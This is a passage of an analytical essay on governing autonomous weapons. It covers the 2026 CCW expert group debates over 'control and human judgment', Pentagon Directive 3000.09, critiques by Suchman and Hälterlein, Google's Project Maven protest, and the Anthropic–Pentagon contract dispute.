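Rules can also govern how a person and a weapon work together. They can limit which targets a weapon may attack, where it may search, how long it may stay active and how many attacks it may make. These limits matter most when nobody can supervise the weapon after launch, because they determine how far the commander's knowledge at launch can be trusted.

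Take the munition that hunts radars. Suppose that a dangerous situation the commander did not foresee, such as a radar moving in beside a clinic, arises on average once for every 5,000 square kilometres that the munition covers for an hour. Over 1,600 square kilometres and six hours, the expected number is:

(1,600 × 6) ÷ 5,000 = 1.92

If such situations arise independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻¹·⁹², or about 85%. If the commander instead limits the munition to a 10-by-10-kilometre box for half an hour, the expected number is 0.01 and the chance about 1%. The weapon and its software are the same in both cases. But the tighter limits make the weapon less useful, because an enemy crew can switch off its radar for half an hour.

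The ICRC defended this approach at the last session of the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, held in Geneva from 31 August to 4 September 2026. According to the transcript in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC's delegate said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. On this view, a careful decision before launch can count as control if the limits are strict enough for the user to anticipate what the weapon will do.

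The draft before the group contained several such limits, which Bonnie Docherty listed for Human Rights Watch in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). A responsible chain of command would oversee the weapon, so that a person could assess whether its use was lawful. The army would restrict the scale of its use, the type of target, the time, the area and the number of attacks. Only a person could change its targets or mission, and someone would be able to deactivate it.

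In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC called for two more provisions. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or that have people as their target profile. The ICRC is concerned about the danger to civilians and surrendering soldiers. It also fears that armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons, and that police forces would adopt them even though human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

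The other provision would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Other objects may have become civilian again by the time the weapon strikes. Earlier drafts had included this restriction, and the ICRC asked the group to restore it. The radar beside the clinic was a military objective by nature, so the restriction would not have protected the clinic, and someone would still have had to consider the people nearby.

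Limits of this kind answer much of the criticism from science and technology studies, because they don't rely on a person who is independent of the machine. They apply to the arrangement that shapes what the person can know. But they only help if they are tight, and the ICRC's delegate pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or time. A commander could therefore comply by writing down limits of six hours and 1,600 square kilometres, unless another rule required those figures to be justified.

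### Which parts belong to the weapon?

Anyone who regulates a whole arrangement has to define which parts belong to it. The campaign group Article 36 (2025) warned negotiators against calling an autonomous weapon an "integrated combination", because the phrase might suggest a single physical unit. The weapon could instead be spread across separate units, such as a drone that finds a target, a computer elsewhere that selects it, and a missile battery that fires.

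The expert group's final report instead describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". To count as a lethal autonomous weapon, this combination must be able to identify, select and attack a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by its operator. The international lawyer Aurel Sari examines this wording in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Earlier drafts had required the components to be functionally integrated. A military weather station would not have counted as integrated with a missile battery just because it sent the battery data, since the battery could fire without the data. Sari thinks the new wording might include much looser networks, whose sensors and computers change from one attack to the next.

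This definition comes closer than older ones to the view that autonomy depends on a configuration, but it also makes the rule harder to apply. An army may not know in advance which configuration will carry out an attack, and Sari suggests that it might have to review the legality of equipment that is not a weapon. Sari also doubts the group chair's statement that the change of wording made no real difference.

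According to a UN transcript, the chair also said the group understood a "specific group of targets" to mean one that the people carrying out the attack had themselves identified, such as a particular enemy formation. If they choose only a category of target and the system finds the members, the weapon still fits the description of an autonomous weapon. The munition in the example is therefore autonomous, because the commander chose a type of radar and left the munition to find one.

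### What governments agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. In 2023, they told the treaty's expert group to draft elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group could therefore work on the rules without settling whether they would be binding.

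Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, who chaired the drafting, asked delegations in 2025 whether people could exercise control indirectly, for instance before a system selected its target (reproduced in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). The group's *Rolling Text* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which allowed either answer. Human Rights Watch complained in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the draft did not plainly prohibit weapons that lacked such control.

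At the final session, the chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". In the original phrase, "human" describes both nouns, but in the proposed one only the judgement clearly has to be human. The UN transcript records a long argument about this.

Israel supported the change because the older wording might suggest that someone must control the weapon throughout its operation. Its delegate said that people could exercise judgement through the weapon's design, the limits on its operation, the planning of the mission and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom also preferred the new wording. It argued that human mechanisms are only some of the controls an army needs, and that the human judgement about the law matters more than the particular controls that put it into effect. Greece and Canada preferred the older wording but could accept the new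 one if the text made clear what people had to do. Bangladesh worried that human involvement would become remote or merely procedural.

The British argument has some force, because a map boundary that a munition cannot cross may protect a village better than a tired operator can. But if software limits count as control, and an officer's assessment at the planning stage counts as judgement, an army could meet a requirement for both without anyone looking at the place where the weapon strikes. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much could have changed since the assessment.

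Another proposal would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate objected that a weapon defending against missiles has only seconds to act, so nobody could intervene meaningfully. This is a good reason not to require constant supervision of air defences, but a much weaker reason to leave a search for targets on land unsupervised.

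The group adopted its report on 4 September. Presenting it to a preparatory meeting, the chair said it requires control and human judgment, specifies how people exercise them, and lists relevant measures, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report also contains measures on responsibility and accountability. Austria's delegate welcomed the common ground but regretted that the group had deleted important paragraphs, and said a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch similarly found that the text fell short of the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

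The group agreed on the wording but not on its effect. On the last day, according to the UN transcript, Türkiye said for the record that references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control. It also opposed using the group's work as a basis for a binding agreement. A court or rival government that wanted to rely on the text would have to address that statement.

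### The November compromise

The treaty's members met again in November for a review conference, and the ICRC urged them in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act at once to preserve meaningful human control. Jurist reports that they gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They will decide whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the drafting is finished.

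The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons. At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate had said that human control is important for complying with the law, but that each state should choose its forms and methods. A rule on those terms would let every army certify its own arrangements. The delegate also thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians.

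On the other side, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a group that wanted a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favour in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes these countries as "supporting or open to negotiating" such an agreement, a weaker commitment. Even 98 firm supporters could not have overruled the United States and Russia, because the body works by consensus. They could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did for anti-personnel landmines, but the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons might not join.

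The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the outcome as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted it. Both reactions are understandable. Governments that had only been discussing elements of an agreement now have to write one, but because they are drafting it before anyone knows whether it will be binding, its terms may be stronger than the powerful states intend to accept in practice.

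### Appropriate levels of judgement

The United States has its own rule, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to control the weapon directly or approve each target. The US government told the UN group in 2018 that no fixed level of judgement suits every weapon and situation, and that people can exercise judgement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon.

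The directive is more specific than that phrase suggests. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a weapon must complete its attacks within a time that matches what its commander and operators intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask a person before continuing. It must also be robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to unintended attacks. Senior officials have to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and Scharre (2023) noted that the revised directive added administrative support for these reviews.

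The munition in the example could probably meet the operating rule without a radio link. Its commander intended it to search for six hours, so a strike in the fifth hour would fall within that time. The senior reviewers might still reject it or demand a shorter search, but the word "appropriate" provides no standard for deciding when to do so. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, which other countries have no right to enforce.

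The phrase does have the advantage of directing attention to judgement, since a person can have a great deal of control over a weapon and still use it thoughtlessly. But people can exercise judgement only under certain conditions, and a directive that leaves the level of judgement open does not guarantee those conditions.

### Time, information and the power to refuse

Most of the proposed provisions secure only some of the conditions for deliberation, and a few need only a person's presence.

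| Provision | Time | Information | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person must approve each target | None guaranteed | None guaranteed | Formal |
| Limits on targets, area, duration and number of attacks | Lets a commander deliberate before launch | Makes it less likely that facts change after launch | Before launch |
| Someone can deactivate the weapon | None guaranteed | None guaranteed | Yes, if that person is watching |
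| Only a person can change the targets or mission | None guaranteed | None guaranteed | Keeps the machine from replacing an earlier human decision |
| Users can understand and predict the weapon | None guaranteed | About the weapon, but not about a particular target | None guaranteed |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Left open | Left open | Left open |

The provisions work best in combination. A detailed view of the target and an off switch are each of little use without the other. The ICRC therefore insisted at the last session that every measure in the draft should apply to every autonomous weapon, even if the details varied. Canada did not regard the measures as obligations that all had to be met together. If its view prevails, an army could choose the ones that are easiest to adopt, such as a chain of command it already has and an off switch that nobody has time to use.

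When a weapon searches for targets by itself, tight limits on where and how long it can operate do the most to support deliberation. The commander can take an hour to study the area, consult a lawyer and decide against the launch. The commander is considering a type of target in a small area, which would not satisfy anyone who wants a person to consider each individual. But this is still real deliberation, and an inspector could compare the limits in the mission order with what the commander knew.

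The limits have a serious gap, because they apply only to weapons that can attack without an operator's intervention. Under the chair's reading, this depends on what a system can do, so an army cannot avoid the limits by seating an operator beside a weapon that would fire anyway. But if engineers remove the automatic mode and make every attack wait for a click, the limits no longer apply, however little the person who clicks has seen. The farm software worked this way from the start, so the limits would not have applied to it.

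A rule for such systems would have to regulate how operators approve targets. It could require a minimum review time whenever the attacker sets the pace, and evidence about the target that did not come from the software. It could also require the screen to offer a third option, to send the target back as unclear, and forbid the army to punish operators for using it. Commanders would object that launchers escape while operators look again. To allow for that, the rule could let commanders request a shorter review time if they write down the reason before the first strike, when the request could still be refused.

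## Should accountability reach beyond the people who operate the weapon?

A minimum review time might have saved the farming family, but it would not have affected the earlier decisions to buy the software and go to war. Lucy Suchman discusses such decisions in "Il/legal War", her chapter in the 2025 book edited by Bächle and Bareis. She argues that if researchers study people, machines and organisations as one system, they should look beyond the battlefield to the institutions that start wars and keep them going, because those institutions are part of the system.

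### From the weapon to the war

Suchman supports meaningful human control. But people who ask how an operator should control a weapon usually assume that armed forces can conduct a war rationally and keep it within limits, and she doubts this. She draws on the philosopher Judith Butler, who argues that the idea of a just war depends on controlling the instruments of destruction, and that no war stays under such control.

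Suchman therefore wants people to control military institutions as well as weapons. These people include "all of us in whose names warfighting is conducted", so the control has to be democratic. Democratic control would require institutions that could prevent an illegal war or hold people accountable for war crimes. She also asks whether human control might include refusing to use a weapon because the war is illegal.

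Her example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 2 March that year, the *Observer* reported on a memo that Katharine Gun, a translator at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, had leaked. In the memo, an official at the American National Security Agency asked GCHQ to help monitor the private communications of United Nations delegates. The United States wanted a Security Council resolution in favour of war, and information about the delegates might help it win their votes.

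Gun hoped the leak would stop Britain from joining the invasion. She confessed so that her colleagues would not face interrogation. When a police officer told her that she worked for the British government, she replied that she worked for the British people. The government charged her under the Official Secrets Act but dropped the case in 2004, after her lawyer threatened to challenge the legal basis of the war in court. By then the United States and its allies had invaded Iraq on false evidence of weapons of mass destruction, despite enormous protests around the world.

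Suchman concludes that democratic and international institutions were much weaker than the interests that favoured war. Better control of weapons would not have changed that. Even if well-informed officers had deliberated over every strike in Iraq, nobody would have been held accountable for the decision to invade.

The law deliberately separates these two questions. The rules on fighting bind both sides equally, whoever started the war, so even soldiers on the side in the wrong must spare civilians. An inquiry can respect this separation and still ask both questions, which in the farm example would mean holding the brigade commander accountable for the forty seconds and ministers for the war.

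Suchman's example, the invasion of Iraq, provides little evidence of how autonomous weapons affect decisions to fight, because the invasion did not depend on them. Such weapons might make those decisions easier, because a government that risks few of its own soldiers may face fewer questions at home.

### Designing a responsible operator

A weapon's designers also make decisions long before anyone uses it. In another chapter of the book, Hälterlein examines how people working on the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) planned to make its artificial intelligence "responsible". FCAS was a European project to connect a new fighter jet, drones and existing aircraft through a shared digital network by about 2040. In 2019, Airbus and the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE set up a working group on the project's ethical and legal problems.

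Wolfgang Koch, the institute's lead scientist, proposed a standard he called "accountable responsibility", under which the design must guarantee that a distinct "somebody" is always responsible. Koch thought automation would help, because software that sorts the data gives an operator a clearer picture. He relied partly on training soldiers in *Innere Führung*, the German armed forces' doctrine that soldiers should act from a sense of moral and democratic responsibility. He also wanted the software to explain its results, so that operators would not simply trust them.

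The project built a demonstrator to test this approach. In a simulated attack on enemy air defences, the screen shows two vehicles filmed from above. The software gives an 83% probability that one of them is a Russian SA-22 air defence system. Red squares mark what the software has classified as a cannon and a radar, and green ticks appear beside the rules of engagement and signals intelligence. The operator can click to review or investigate the result.

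Hälterlein argues that this operator cannot bear the responsibility the design assigns. Checking every vehicle would use up the time automation was supposed to save, but an operator who skips the checks has to trust the software. A red square around a radar does not explain why the software identified it as a radar, or as part of an SA-22 rather than another vehicle. On a crowded street, the operator might also overlook a vehicle whose probability fell just below the threshold for highlighting.

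Hälterlein calls the approach neoliberal, meaning that it makes individuals responsible for managing a danger instead of imposing binding rules. He points out that European and German strategies for civilian AI reserve voluntary codes and ethical design mainly for low-risk products. Those strategies exclude weapons, but FCAS applied the same methods to some of the most dangerous software.

He worked from documents and a prototype and did not observe operators using it, so he has not shown how often they would make mistakes. Checking does not always cancel the benefit of speed, either. If software found two vehicles in a few seconds, the operator could still have several minutes to examine them. But a group of Airbus engineers had also recognised the problem. In 2021, after applying the European Union's 131 questions about trustworthy AI to several possible uses of FCAS, they wrote that human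 intervention reduces operational efficiency and recommended building human control into the design at its most important points. If designers know they are trading an operator's control for speed, they and the officials who accept the design should have to justify that choice.

France and Germany abandoned their joint fighter in June 2026 because the companies could not agree, according to Space War's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project*. But a German official said the project's network, which he called its "actual core", would continue. Hälterlein's criticism therefore still matters, because software that finds and labels targets could be part of such a network whichever aircraft it connects.

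### Engineers who refused

Hälterlein ends by asking whether responsible engineers should refuse to develop military technology at all. In 2018, some Google employees tried to make their company refuse such work after they learned that it was helping the Pentagon analyse drone video for Project Maven. Several thousand signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, stating that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned.

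Google replied that the software only flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses. In June 2018 it decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The employees had made a powerful company explain its work and change its policy, which few outsiders could have done.

But the protest did not stop Maven, which later became a system for ordering strikes. This supports the employees' view that they could not judge the software only by its first use. Google also dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. Employees can refuse to take part in work they think is wrong, but they cannot bind their employer's later managers or its competitors.

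### A contract as a limit on war

A supplier can also sell to an army while restricting what the army may do with the product. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to add the words "any lawful use" to its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a court opinion. The AI company Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to accept the new wording. It refused on 26 February, putting at risk a contract worth up to $200 million.

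Anthropic supported some military uses of AI. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), stressed the importance of using AI to defend democracies and listed intelligence analysis among Claude's existing military uses. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability. In a later statement quoted by Built In, the company said that today's leading models were not "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons" and would endanger American soldiers and civilians.

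Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want to use AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. It was asking to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Bellan (2026), in *Anthropic vs. the Pentagon*, reports that Hegseth argued a vendor's rules should not limit the department. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed less about how the armed forces should use Claude in the near future than about who could decide.

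In March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered its products removed within 180 days. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, but not to use wider government powers to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms. In September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under a 2018 procurement law. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant one.

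OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had refused. *Our agreement with the Department of War* publishes the contract wording that includes it, but also says that nobody may use OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI relies partly on technical limits: its models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and it runs software that it says can verify whether the Pentagon is respecting its limits. This gives OpenAI a way to notice violations that a written promise alone would not. But a model in the cloud could still choose a target and send its position to a weapon.

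OpenAI also claimed that its contract locks in the current law on autonomous weapons. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) examined the published wording and Supreme Court precedent in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* and concluded that the claim appears to be wrong. If they are right, a later change in the law could widen what the Pentagon may do with the models. Even now, the Pentagon's directive does not require a person to approve each target.

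Neither company's limit on autonomous weapons covers software that recommends targets for a person to approve. Two days after Anthropic's refusal, the United States went to war with Iran, and Maven reportedly used Claude in that war to help propose and rank targets. A ban on autonomous warfare would not have prevented this use because it is decision support, no matter how little time people had to approve the targets.

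Hegseth had a serious point about who should decide, because voters can remove a president, but they did not choose Amodei and cannot remove him. A company can also change its terms for commercial reasons, as Google changed its principles. However, "any lawful use" leaves the decision to the law, and American law leaves much of it to the Pentagon. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Rosen treats the conflict as a sign of a larger problem. If Congress had set clear limits on autonomous weapons, much less would have depended on a contract negotiation.

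Disclosing how its product fails is one duty a supplier has that does not compete with elected government. Anthropic's public warning left the Pentagon free to find another model or test Claude for itself. After that warning, a commander who used Claude in an autonomous weapon would also find it harder to claim that nobody could have known the risk. In the farm example, an executive who hid a warning about irrigation pipes would have kept the army from learning of the risk.

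### How far can accountability spread?

If an inquiry includes designers, suppliers, ministers and voters, blame may spread so widely that nobody feels answerable. A general could tell the farming family that society as a whole was responsible, and nobody would have to resign. This is the problem of many hands on a national scale, and Suchman's phrase "all of us" does little to prevent it.

Distinguishing responsibility from accountability clarifies the role of citizens, who in a democracy are mostly the people to whom others owe an explanation. They did not choose the software's threshold, but they can demand that a minister explain why the army bought the software. Gun gave citizens information they needed to judge their government, without claiming that every British citizen was guilty of spying on diplomats. Ministers, officials and suppliers still have to answer for particular decisions,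 such as accepting a test or concealing a warning. Adding them to the inquiry does not excuse an operator who saw the pipes and approved the strike anyway.

A more practical worry is that campaigning for disarmament could take effort away from rules that governments might soon accept. Negotiators in Geneva could not agree on whether their next text should be binding. The governments that resisted a binding text are unlikely to give up whole classes of weapons, let alone dismantle the institutions that Suchman blames for perpetuating war. An army could adopt limits on search areas and review times much sooner.

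Suchman calls arms control and disarmament essential for reducing the worst abuses of war, and describes the call for meaningful human control as "vital to the project of limiting warfighting's further automation". This answers the charge that she would abandon achievable rules for a distant ideal. But diplomats and campaigners have limited time and money, and she gives no guidance on how to divide them between those rules and her broader aims. She recommends more diplomacy and new forms of democratic accountability without specifying what powers a parliament or court should gain. Her proposal would be easier to judge if she had said, for example, whether a legislature should approve each new use of a targeting system.

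Democratic control might also produce the opposite of what she wants. Elected governments may authorise autonomous weapons, and voters may support them because the weapons protect their country's soldiers. The Iraq war had a form of democratic approval. The US Congress authorised it in October 2002, and the British House of Commons voted for it by 412 to 149 in March 2003.

Suchman could reply that a vote is not control if the people voting have been misled. A parliament needs the conditions for deliberation as much as an operator does. Members of the House of Commons had the power to refuse, but much of what the government had told them about Iraq's weapons was false. Better information might have changed the result, but a well-informed majority can still choose a war or a weapon that Suchman opposes.

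The farming family would not have had a vote in any case. A government answers to its own citizens, while the people its weapons kill often live in another country, so even an honest and well-informed democracy may give their lives too little weight. Suchman partly allows for this by asking for stronger international and democratic institutions. She does not develop the point that an arms control treaty can limit what a majority in one country may authorise against people in another. Such a treaty works only if that country agrees to it and stays bound when its government changes.
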